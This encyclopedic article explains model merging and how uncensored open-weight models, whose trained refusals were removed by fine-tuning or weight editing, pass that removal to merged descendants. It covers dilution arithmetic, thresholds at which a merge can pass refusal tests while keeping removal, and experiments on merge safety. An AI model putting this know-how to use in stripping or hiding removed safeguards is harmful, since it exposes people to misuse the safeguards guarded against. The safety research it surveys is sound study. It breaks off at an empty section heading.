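# Model merging and the spread of removed safeguards through open-weight model families

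## How model merging works and how uncensored models enter it

Model merging makes a new AI model by combining the parameters of two or more existing models, without further training. People apply it mostly to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and mostly to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. MergeKit, a popular merging tool, runs on an ordinary laptop. Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them. Other people then remove the refusals and publish the altered copies, some of which are used in merges.

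### Weights, fine-tunes and trained refusals

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report on the website of the public radio station WYSU, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) put the typical size of open models at between one billion and somewhat over 70 billion parameters. A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parameters, meaning how many layers there are, how wide each one is and how they connect. Two models with the same architecture have parameters in the same positions but with different values.

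Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most people start from one that somebody else has trained. Training an existing model further produces a fine-tune. A fine-tune for medicine, for example, has the same architecture as the original model, and its weights usually differ only slightly. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the task vector, which records everything the extra training changed. An adapter stores such changes in a much smaller file, often in a format called LoRA, and anyone can add it to a compatible model.

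A model's release is the version its developer originally publishes. It normally comes with safeguards, meaning trained behaviour that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The filters that a company may place around its own chatbot are separate and are not part of the downloaded model. Large AI companies employ a great many workers to teach models when and how to refuse, according to WYSU. The model stores what it learns from this training in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, and anyone who has the weights can change it.

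10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes two broad ways people remove refusals. One is further training on examples in which the model complies with requests that the released version would have refused. The other is editing the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. Both methods produce an uncensored model, meaning one that someone deliberately changed to refuse less. A weakened model, by contrast, lost some of its refusals as a side effect of training for another purpose, perhaps without its maker noticing. Researchers compare such models by their compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

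Neither kind of removal needs to alter the architecture, and both start from the released weights. A merging tool can therefore treat an uncensored model like any other fine-tune of that release, such as one for medicine or poetry.

### What a merge takes in and gives out

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, its parents, into one new set of weights. The simplest method averages each weight across the parents. If a weight is 0.40 in one parent and 0.44 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.42, but the person merging can also give one parent more influence. Other methods work on task vectors, the changes that fine-tuning made to a base model's weights, and prune or rescale those changes before adding them up. A model made from another, directly or over several steps, is its descendant. The record of which models came from which is called the family tree, though it soon stops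 being a strict tree because merges have several parents.

A merged model usually takes no more computing power to run than one of its parents, unlike an ensemble, which runs every model on every question and combines their answers by some rule. But MergeKit can build larger models. It can stack layers from different models, which its users nicknamed Frankenmerging, or combine several models into a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each piece of text to some of its parts.

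Basic merging averages the parent models' weights and uses no training data. Some other methods use data to decide how much each parent should count, and methods that search for good recipes have to test the candidates. Averaging also takes little computing power. Goddard and colleagues built MergeKit to load only the weights that each step requires, so it can merge models too big for a computer's working memory. According to the software's description page, Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a merge can run entirely on an ordinary processor, or faster on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory. Someone can therefore merge uncensored weights into another model without the harmful examples or the hardware that further training would require.

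Averaging requires parent models with the same architecture and size, because each weight in one model is averaged with the corresponding weight in the other. The parents also need a common ancestor, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units and adjusting the connections on either side to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have thousands of units. Two networks that started from different random numbers will almost certainly have settled on different orderings, so averaging them blends units that do unrelated jobs and can produce a useless model even when both parents are excellent.

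Fine-tunes of one pretrained model avoid this problem because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in the ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call shared pretraining the most important single factor in whether two language models can be merged. They describe how the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, tends to stay low along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tunes of one ancestor. Between two independently trained networks, the loss tends to rise into a barrier, and the average lies somewhere on that barrier. The theoretical upper limit on the damage from averaging also grows with the square of the distance between the parents.

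Researchers have tried to get around the requirement by reordering one of two unrelated networks to line up with the other before averaging them. Goddard and colleagues judged in 2024 that these techniques were not yet as widely adopted or as successful as merging from a common start. Methods that join models of different architectures need extra training, which puts them outside the definition of a merge. In practice, merging mostly happens within families, among the fine-tunes of one release or of the pretrained model behind it, so an uncensored version of a popular release has many compatible models to merge with.

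### From weight averaging to MergeKit

Goddard and colleagues trace the idea of averaging models' weights to a 1996 paper by Joachim Utans, while Song and Zheng begin with two results from 2018. Garipov and colleagues found that low-loss curves connect separately trained networks, and Izmailov and colleagues showed that averaging snapshots from a single training run produces a model that performs better on new data. "Model soups", which average several fine-tunes, appeared in 2022. Task arithmetic followed, which adds the difference in weights between a fine-tune and its ancestor, called a task vector, to another model or subtracts it. Methods that trim task vectors to keep them from interfering with each other followed in 2023.

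Most of this work stayed in research papers, often without usable code. *Arcee AI takes leading role in model merging innovations* (MacCarthy, 2024) reports that this gap led Charles Goddard, a software engineer who had worked at NASA and Apple, to write MergeKit. The tool appeared in the second half of 2023 and spread fast. In January 2024 Goddard and his project joined Arcee, an American company that trains small language models for businesses. In the announcement, *Arcee AI and mergekit unite* (McQuade and Goddard, 2024), Goddard explained that he had wanted a platform for experiments "that anyone can use, even with low-end hardware".

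In the MergeKit paper, published at the computational linguistics conference EMNLP in November 2024, Goddard and colleagues wrote that the tool had by then helped people merge thousands of models, including some of the strongest open ones at the time. One version of the paper charted the top 50 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by automated tests, and put the highest merge in 17th place. Most of the leading merges had 7 to 13 billion weights, while the unmerged models above them mostly had 35 billion or more. Merging attracted hobbyists with one graphics card because it could produce, for almost no money, a small model that ranked among much larger ones.

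In one example from the paper, Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama 2. A simple average of the two scored slightly higher than either parent. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 39.1, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 48.4, against 46.4 for the better parent. The paper also states that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but one of the four scored 36.4 on the exam questions, below Meditron's 38.4. All six tests measured knowledge and reasoning, and none measured refusals, although the chat model had trained safeguards and Meditron was trained for a different purpose.

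Later results were less encouraging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) tested merging on the kind of mixed and possibly conflicting models that people find online. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method in the study, reliably improved on the base model. The more elaborate methods typically brought no notable improvement. A high place on a 2024 leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that merging improves models in general, though it helps explain why so many people took up merging.

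Ease of use also helps explain it. MergeKit at first required a command line. Arcee then put a web form on Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are published, and ran it on the site's powerful graphics hardware, so users don't need a suitable computer of their own. The user uploads a recipe or picks a ready-made one, then enters an access token and a name for the new model. The form merges the models and uploads the result to the user's page.

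MergeKit v0.1, released in February 2025, extended the tool to nearly any architecture, including models for images and speech, though the parent models still had to share an architecture and size (Goddard and Atkins, 2025, *Meet MergeKit v0.1*). The release also moved MergeKit to a Business Source License, under which large companies were asked to negotiate terms while private and research use remained free. On 31 October 2025 the company returned MergeKit to a standard open-source licence, the LGPL v3. *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* (Atkins, 2025) explains that the company did so because even users the restriction did not affect had to check with their lawyers.

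As of 2026, Arcee AI lists more than a dozen merging methods for MergeKit, which can also turn a fine-tune's changes into an adapter. MergeKit can chain merges, with later steps using the output of earlier ones, so a published model may have ancestors that nobody published. It also drafts a model card, the page that describes an uploaded model and may list its parents. The uploader can keep, edit or replace the draft. KDnuggets' *Merging Language Models with Unsloth Studio* describes a free merging interface that Unsloth AI released in March 2026, which requires no code and runs in a browser on the user's own machine.

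### Why uncensored models become parents

Someone who only wants a model without refusals can download an uncensored one. According to 10a Labs, people usually merge uncensored models to improve their other abilities, such as reasoning. Merging can combine one parent model's lack of refusals with another's stronger abilities. People's reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse vary widely.

Fiction is a prominent reason for using uncensored models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is a close reading of 134 discussion threads from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members used uncensored fine-tunes for horror stories, which often need villains who threaten people, and for erotic role play, which some defended as an outlet and as safer than conventional pornography. The threads, all from one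 forum, show that these motives exist and how people argue for them, but not how common they are.

The same members complained about refusals in general. They called the filters of commercial chatbots "paternalistic" and compared a model made safe through restrictions to a knife too dull to cut. Part of the complaint is practical and concerns over-refusal, in which a model turns down innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. WYSU reports similar complaints from users of the big commercial chatbots. Part of it is political. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that he does not want to work in the climate this creates. A person can hold that view without wanting to build a weapon. But the removal methods described above do not remove only the refusals that annoy people, so a model that no longer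 refuses to write a murder scene may well no longer refuse to help plan a real murder.

Research is a smaller but solid reason to use models without safeguards. For example, a model that refuses to write phishing messages cannot generate examples to train a phishing detector. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without safeguards help to catch criminals and study cyberattacks, and an academic at a US counterterrorism research centre suggested that police could use them to simulate a possible attack.

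10a Labs searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found 1,643 projects that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious because they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the missing safeguards. The rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. These figures count published software and don't show what share of users misuse the models. For example, only 92 of the projects were for erotic role play or storytelling, but people who use models for either at home have no reason to publish code. Direct evidence of what people do with the models is anecdotal because nobody monitors models run on private computers. WYSU, for instance, relays that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing.

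People merge uncensored models for different reasons, but the merge passes on the weights whatever the reason. Someone may choose an uncensored parent for its prose, blend it with a good general model and publish the result under a new name. The next person may then use that result as a parent without checking its ancestry. This raises questions of inheritance and traceability. The inheritance question is whether the descendants also comply with harmful requests, and how far that compliance fades as ordinary models dilute it. The traceability question is whether someone who later finds such a model can work out which release it came from and through which parents.

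## What the mathematics of merging predicts about refusals

Merging is arithmetic on weights, so anyone who knows the recipe for a simple merge can calculate how much of an uncensored parent's changes ended up in the result. The merged model's behaviour is harder to predict, because a model's answers do not change in proportion to its weights.

### The skill part and the removal part

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, set out the formula that many merging methods build on:

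θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_t τ_t

θ (theta) is a complete set of weights, a list of billions of numbers. θ_base is the model from which all the parents descend, here a developer's release with its safeguards. τ_t (tau) is the task vector of parent number t, which is the parent's weights minus those of the base. λ_t (lambda) sets how strongly that parent counts, and Σ means adding up over all parents. Each weight in the merge therefore equals the release's weight plus the sum of the parents' scaled changes to it. If the λ values add up to one, the result is an ordinary weighted average of the parents.

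Suppose someone trains a release to write better fiction and then removes its refusals. Call the changes from the first step s, the skill part, and those from the second step r, the removal part. The uncensored model's task vector is s + r. Merging it with another parent, whose values carry a prime mark, gives:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(s + r) + λ′τ′

Multiplying out the bracket gives λs + λr, so λ scales the fiction skill and the removal part equally, and no value of λ can add one without the other.

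That leaves open whether a task vector can capture a tendency as diffuse as willingness to answer. Ilharco and colleagues tested a comparable tendency in GPT-2 Large, an older text generator. They trained it on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, with little damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%. Toxicity is not the same as refusal, but both are behavioral tendencies rather than knowledge, and in this experiment one of them could be increased or reduced by adding or subtracting a vector.

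### How the methods treat small, large and conflicting changes

Plain averaging scales every change equally. Other methods sort changes by size or direction, so they can keep more of the safeguard removal than averaging does, or less of it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that fine-tuning usually moves a weight by no more than 0.002. The toy example below gives both parents equal influence and uses changes of that order, in units of 0.0001, for three weights that the removal altered.

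| Weight | Change in the uncensored parent | Change in the intact parent | Linear average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Large change | +16 | 0 | +8 | +16 |
| Conflicting change | +12 | −8 | +2 | +12 |

Linear averaging halves the first two changes and nearly cancels the third. The change that removes refusals should therefore survive at half strength, except where the other parent's training moved the same weights in the opposite direction.

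In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) designed TIES to stop parents from interfering with each other. It first resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, keeps the sign of the total, and averages only the changes that have this sign. Yadav and colleagues found that eleven fine-tuned models performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them.

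The last step matters most for refusals because its average leaves out parents whose change is zero or has the wrong sign. A large removal change can therefore pass through at full size, where plain averaging of two parents would have halved it. A final scaling factor then applies to the whole merged task vector. If the removal consists of many small changes, the first step could instead delete them. This is more likely if the same parent also learned a skill through large changes, because trimming ranks all of a parent's changes together. None of the published tests of trimming described here measured refusals, so the claim that small changes are redundant may not hold for refusals.

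DARE deletes a random share p of each parent's changes, regardless of their size, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected effect on each layer's output the same. Deleting half the changes, for instance, doubles the rest. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes, and 99% in large models, with little loss of ability. A removal part spread over thousands of weights should survive, since the random errors largely cancel when a layer adds them up. What happens to it next depends on how the thinned task vectors are combined, for example by averaging or TIES.

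*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for DARE's success. It argues that random deletion is sufficient but not necessary, and that performance depends on whether the errors are random relative to the directions in which the model is sensitive. Its test scaled positive and negative weight changes by different factors, and performance held up only when the errors were random in this sense. For refusals, the reassuring average therefore applies to random deletion, but a rule that happens to select the weights involved in removing safeguards could have a quite different effect.

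SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. *SimMerge* (2026) describes scaling both sets of weights to the same length, picking a point on the arc between them, and restoring the average length. Goddard and colleagues argue that the arc often meets a lower loss barrier than the straight line does. For close relatives, the two routes almost coincide, because fine-tuning changes weights so little that both sets point in nearly the same direction. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) gives the usual rule of switching to plain averaging in that case. Ordinary SLERP therefore keeps about half of the removal part.

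*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) defines another version, which applies SLERP to the task vectors. Arcee AI lists a MergeKit method that can also do this. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for unrelated tasks tend to lie almost at right angles. In that case, each keeps about 71% (the sine of 45 degrees) of its strength at the midpoint, and so does the removal part inside it.

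Some other MergeKit methods fit neither pattern. Model Breadcrumbs drops the largest weight changes as well as the smallest, so it would cut out any part of a safeguard removal that consists of a few extreme edits. Layer stacking copies whole layers from one parent, so any part of the removal in those layers is kept at full strength.

With the same parents, TIES can also give different results depending on whether one measures changes from the release or from the pretrained model behind it, whereas averaging gives the same result either way. Suppose the developer's chat training raised a weight by 10 units and the removal lowered it by 4. Measured from the release, the uncensored parent has a change of −4 and an intact parent has none, so TIES can keep the removal in full. Measured from the pretrained model, the parents have changes of +6 and +10, and their average of +8 contains half of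 the removal.

### A test of what size does

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined the role of size with two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model. They trained one to refuse harmful requests that use tricks to get past safeguards, and the other to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale. They merged the two in equal shares by averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES, which randomly deletes changes before applying the TIES steps.

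The refusal model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and the refusal model's weight changes were four to five times larger in every layer. All four merges refused 81 to 85% of the harmful requests, compared with 88% for the refusal model, while grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%. Where the two models' changes had opposite signs, the refusal model determined the outcome for 73.5% of the weights. SLERP gave almost the same results as averaging because the two models' weights pointed in nearly the same direction, so MergeKit used linear interpolation instead.

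Refusal prevailed in this experiment because it was the larger change, so the result doesn't show that refusals generally survive merging well. When someone merges an uncensored model with an intact one and measures changes from the released model, the refusals are already in θ_base. The intact parent then has no refusal change to counter the removal, so the removal may be the larger change on the weights that matter. By the same logic, a strongly trained removal would survive well. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of tasks, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it decides the outcome.

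### Dilution and thresholds

Repeated merging with intact models dilutes the removal part. If the uncensored fiction model is averaged half and half with an intact descendant of the same release, one that still refuses and whose own changes don't touch the removal part, the merge keeps 1/2 of r. A second such merge with another intact relative leaves 1/4, a third leaves 1/8, and n merges leave 1/2ⁿ. The fiction skill shrinks at the same rate unless the other parents have it too. Real family trees are more complicated, since an uncensored ancestor can enter through several parents at once.

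If compliance followed the weights in proportion, an uncensored model that answers every harmful request would have descendants that answer 50%, 25% and 12.5% of them. But a model usually has to start an answer one way or the other. One plausible picture is that refusing and complying compete over the first few words, and that a small shift in the weights changes little until the balance tips. A simple formula for this uses k for the share of the removal part that remains:

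compliance rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(k − 0.3)))

The threshold, 0.3, is the share at which the model complies half the time, and the 20 sets how sharply behaviour changes around it. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

| Model | Share of removal part left | Compliance if proportional | Compliance with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored parent | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| First merge | 1/2 | 50% | 98% |
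| Second merge | 1/4 | 25% | 27% |
| Third merge | 1/8 | 12.5% | 3% |

The first merge behaves almost exactly like its uncensored parent, although it keeps only half of the removal part. Compliance drops sharply between the first and second merges. With a threshold of 0.1, all three descendants would mostly comply, and with 0.7 even the first would refuse nearly everything. Different kinds of real requests probably have different thresholds, so a model might start refusing questions about weapons a generation before it refuses questions about hacking. The measured compliance rate would then fall more gradually than in the table.

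In the Gemma experiment, averaging the parents' weights did not average their refusal rates. The parents refused 88.0% and 0.8% of the harmful requests, a midpoint of about 44%, but the averaged model refused 81.1%. Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal parent on only 9,000 examples, which made its changes smaller. It refused 77% by itself, and the averaged model refused 58.8%, still above the midpoint but by less. Merging with TIES gave a rate of 69.2%, and DARE-TIES gave only 29.2%, about the same as the untouched Gemma model. This is what one would expect if the larger change had been well past a threshold and the smaller one was close to it. However, the retrained parent also refused less before merging, so the difference may not be due to the size of the change alone.

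*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their pretrained versions in varying proportions. Scores on a test of toxic output got worse as the pretrained share grew, then levelled off near the pretrained model's score. The paper concludes that any such blend is at least as safe as the pretrained model alone, but the arithmetic does not support so general a claim. A merge can score outside the range of its parents, as the medical merge described earlier did when it outscored both on exam questions, and nothing confines safety scores to that range either.

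Thresholds have two further consequences. First, a third-generation merge that refuses nearly everything would still contain an eighth of the removal part, so a refusal test could miss an uncensored ancestor that a comparison of weights might reveal. Second, the removal part can build up again. Averaging cannot raise its share above that of the parent with the most, but task arithmetic can, because it adds task vectors and its λ values need not add up to one. Two models that both refuse could each contribute a quarter and produce a merge with half, which is above the threshold in the toy example, and testing each parent separately would not reveal this.

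### Why relatives can be averaged at all

All of this assumes that the average of two models is a working model. Fine-tunes of one ancestor usually meet this condition because the loss stays low along the line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. *Model Merging*, a tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reviews the evidence for when this holds. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies with different random noise. Copies that had shared enough early training settled in the same low-loss region, with no barrier of higher loss between them. Later work found that pretraining on a large image collection consistently removed the barriers between image models fine-tuned from the pretrained network. Models fine-tuned for the same task also ended up close together,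 even when their training data differed.

An uncensored model made from a release starts in that low-loss region and, judging by the typical size of fine-tuning changes, hardly moves. It can therefore merge smoothly with its intact relatives. But the region is defined by loss on the data that researchers measure, and harmful requests are a tiny part of ordinary text. Two models can be close together in the region and still respond in opposite ways to a request for a bomb recipe. Shared ancestry therefore predicts that their merge will write fluently, but not whether it will refuse such requests.

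Theory is no more helpful on this point. Song and Zheng's upper limit on the damage from averaging starts from the mean of the two parents' losses. For a loss that scores refusals, that mean would already be halfway between the intact parent's good value and the uncensored parent's bad one. They also note that nobody has fully explained why the region around a large language model is broad enough to hold such varied fine-tunes.

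Some descendants fall outside the region. Yu and colleagues found that continued pretraining, which trains a model further on large amounts of raw text, quickly raises weight changes to about 0.03, fifteen times the usual size, and that DARE then stops working. Merges with such a model may fail altogether, and the dilution example doesn't apply to them.

### Why refusals may be easy to lose and to recover

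Suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals can remove them only if that pattern is compact enough to suppress without ruining the model. Researchers often describe the pattern as a direction in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The further a request moves this list along the direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) proposes the reverse edit, which strengthens safeguards through a "rank-one" change, meaning a weight change built from a single pair of directions.

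Researchers still disagree about how compact refusal is. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes a method for selective refusal by arithmetic on part of a model's weights, cites a 2025 paper that calls the refusal direction universal across languages and a 2026 paper titled *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction*. The Gemma experiment also gives a mixed picture. Choudhary and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that move information between words, to see which ones each behaviour needed. Refusal needed 63 of the 104 heads and harm grading needed 76, so neither was confined to a small part of the model. But in the DARE-TIES merge, only 5 of the 17 heads that had been needed for refusal but not for harm grading were still necessary, and the merged model still refused 85.3% of the harmful requests.

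If the compact picture is roughly right, refusals are fragile, because training for another purpose can accidentally change the small part of the model they depend on. Recovery is plausible for the same reason. An edit that suppresses one direction leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request. Averaging the edited model with an intact relative restores the suppressed signal at half strength, which may be enough to cross the threshold for refusal. Long training on compliant answers may have altered more of the model, in which case averaging might recover less.

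Alexandrov and colleagues describe a related effect in language adaptation. When they adapted English-centred models to German and Bulgarian, the models forgot some of their English abilities. Repeatedly training two copies on separate slices of the data and averaging them kept the changes smaller and reduced the forgetting. Their Bulgarian version of Llama-3-8B beat the original chat model by 10.9% on Bulgarian tests and by 1.3% on English ones. The explanation is that each task vector consists of a common improvement plus random error, so averaging K models keeps the common part and shrinks the error by a factor of √K.

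Averaging may restore some of a weakened model's refusals, since their loss may be partly an error specific to that model. If both parents are uncensored, however, they share the removal of refusals and averaging preserves it in full, so diluting it requires a parent that still refuses.

### Where the prediction could fail

Averaging shrinks the removal part exactly in proportion, but predictions about behaviour rest on further assumptions, including that a model responds roughly linearly to weight changes. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this assumption on image models by replacing each with a linear approximation. Adding task vectors worked noticeably worse in the approximations than in the real models, so the success of task arithmetic must depend partly on non-linear behaviour. However, the approximations were better at subtracting a task. Linearity is therefore a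 useful first guess, but it can mislead in either direction.

The calculation also assumes that the parents do not interact. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that task vectors at right angles can combine with little interference, and results on pairs of image tasks supported this, with merged models keeping 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialists on average. In the Gemma experiment the two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, yet harm grading collapsed. Shrinking the refusal model's changes did not restore it under averaging, SLERP or TIES. So right angles do not guarantee that two parents won't affect each other's behaviour. Another parent's skill could weaken refusals, or the removal of refusals, without directly opposing either.

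The split into s and r is also a simplification. It is clean when someone removes refusals in a separate step. But a model trained once on both violent fiction and compliant answers has one task vector, and it may be impossible to tell which changes belong to the skill. A parent that appears intact may also have weakened refusals, and so have a removal part of its own.

Some results would count against this account even though its threshold is adjustable. Compliance might rise as an intact parent's share of the average grows. Two parents that refuse reliably and have no removal in their ancestry might also produce an average that complies. That would point to interaction between skills, and *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which merging skill models into a safe one made it less safe. The account would also fail if a threshold measured with one intact partner did not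 hold for similar partners, because the removal part's share would then no longer predict behaviour. Compliance that persists when the removal part's share is 1/8 would contradict only the proportional version and would be consistent with a low threshold.

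## Experiments that merge safer and less safe models

A merged model has to be tested to find out whether it refuses harmful requests, because knowing how much of a parent's changes reached it is not enough. Earlier papers on merging mostly measured knowledge and reasoning. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) also measured safety in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, which they believed was the first such evaluation of merged models. They merged chat models that nearly always refuse harmful requests with specialist models that refuse less often, a combination that might appeal to anyone who wants a chatbot with expert knowledge.

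### Chat models merged with specialists

The experiments used five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are general chat models with trained safeguards. OpenBioLLM specializes in biology and medicine, MAmmoTH in science and mathematics, and WizardMath in mathematics. Hammoud and colleagues gave the parents and the merges the same 1,733 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public test set. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled safe. The percentage labelled unsafe is close to the compliance rate but not identical to it, because a rambling or useless reply can also count as safe.

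The merges used TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP, with settings such as the specialist's influence chosen in several ways. A grid search tried every combination from a short list and kept the merge that was most accurate on tests of the specialist's subject. EvoMM, an automated method, tries a handful of random settings, scores the resulting merges on sample questions, and then tries new settings close to the best ones. LM-Cocktail averages the parents without a search, giving more weight to those that better predict the answers to the sample questions.

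For each approach, Hammoud and colleagues reported the merge with the best subject accuracy, whatever its safety score, so the figures describe merges picked for accuracy rather than typical merges. People who merge models for a purpose probably choose in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, and its last column shows a variant that adds refusals to the sample data.

| Parents and their scores | Method | Grid search | Tuned on subject data | Tuned on subject data and refusals |
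|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| | LM-Cocktail | – | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH 64.8 | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| | LM-Cocktail | – | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH 65.0 | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
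| | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| | LM-Cocktail | – | 62.3 | 65.3 |

All 30 merges scored below their safest parent, but the size of the drop varied widely, and the specialist's own score was a poor predictor of it. OpenBioLLM was the least safe parent, yet its grid-search merge with Llama under TIES gave safe answers 89.3% of the time. The merge's unsafe rate of 10.7% was about five times Llama's 2.1% and about a fifth of OpenBioLLM's 51.7%. MAmmoTH was safer than OpenBioLLM but lowered safety more when merged. Its TIES merge with Mistral scored 72.7%, much closer to MAmmoTH's 64.8% than to Mistral's 91.5%. Excluding the last column, every Llama merge scored above the midpoint of its parents and every merge of Mistral with MAmmoTH scored below it. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral merges better than the Llama ones.

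The difference could come from how strongly each merge applies the specialist's changes. With two parents, the chat model serves as the base, so the merge is the chat model plus a trimmed and scaled copy of the specialist's changes. TIES then has no conflicting signs to resolve, which may be why TIES and DARE-TIES scored within a point of each other in every two-parent test. The search for accuracy may have picked settings that apply OpenBioLLM's changes weakly and MAmmoTH's strongly. Alternatively, Llama's refusals may withstand strongly applied changes better than Mistral's do. The tables list the winning merges' scores but not their settings, so they don't show which explanation is right.

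### Merges less safe than any of their parents

Five of the 30 merges scored below their least safe parent, and all five were tuned on subject data alone. Two were merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH, which scored 61.6% and 60.6%, slightly below MAmmoTH's 64.8%. The other three added WizardMath as a third parent, and the least safe parent in that group scored 65.0%. The LM-Cocktail average was slightly lower at 62.3%, but the TIES and DARE-TIES merges were much lower, at 49.1% and 48.3%.

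Merging three models that each answered most harmful prompts safely produced one that answered half of them unsafely. With 1,733 prompts, a score near 60% has a sampling uncertainty of about two points either way, so gaps of three or four points could be partly due to chance, but a gap of 16 points could not.

The 49.1% merge lost safety without gaining expertise. On ARC, a test of science questions, it got 56.2% right, compared with 57.2% for MAmmoTH alone and 59.2% for the grid-search merge. Tuning had made the model worse at the task it was tuned for, which suggests a problem with the sample data. The specialist models had generated both the sample questions and the answers, so EvoMM was fitting its merges to answers that were presumably sometimes wrong.

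Hammoud and colleagues checked this on one pair, Llama and OpenBioLLM, by replacing the homemade questions with real ones from public tests. The subject-only TIES merge rose from 79.8% safe to 89.7%, about level with the grid search, and its accuracy also improved slightly. Poor tuning data therefore caused much of the damage in that pair. They did not repeat the check on the three-parent merge, where the fall was largest.

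Merging without automated tuning can produce a similar result. Hammoud and colleagues also scored a public merge of seven models, made with DARE, that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. The merge scored 53.0%, although three of the seven models scored above 90% and the lowest scored 61.8%.

### Tuning for refusals as well

Hammoud and colleagues reasoned that a merge should treat refusing as a skill, like biology, and that the tuning should reward it. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, since a model with safeguards might decline to, and then asked all the parent models those questions. They used Llama Guard 2 to identify the refusals, kept one per question as the target answer, and discarded questions that no parent refused. EvoMM then searched for settings that reproduced both these refusals and the specialists' subject answers, with the subject answers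 given 0.3 times the weight of the refusals. Each set had 1,000 examples, and a search took about 45 minutes on four data-centre graphics cards.

This worked well for Llama and OpenBioLLM. The TIES and DARE-TIES merges were 96% safe, two points below Llama, and scored about two points higher than OpenBioLLM on its own subject. It worked less well for Mistral and MAmmoTH, where the safest merge scored 78.3%, 13 points below Mistral. The three-parent TIES merge rose from 49.1% to 76.6%, no better than the grid search had managed without refusal data.

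Giving the subject answers the same weight as the refusals lowered the safety of the Llama merge under TIES to 88.9% and did not improve its accuracy. Doubling the length of the search raised safety from 96.0% to 97.3% but lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%.

The test used Llama Guard 2 both to choose the refusals for tuning and to score the final results. This is a weakness because the search may have found merges that suit this judge in particular. Hammoud and colleagues point out that the method also needs at least one parent that refuses, since uncensored parents provide no refusals to collect. Other researchers have tried to restore refusals with different merging methods, which share some of these limits.

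### The missing test with an uncensored parent

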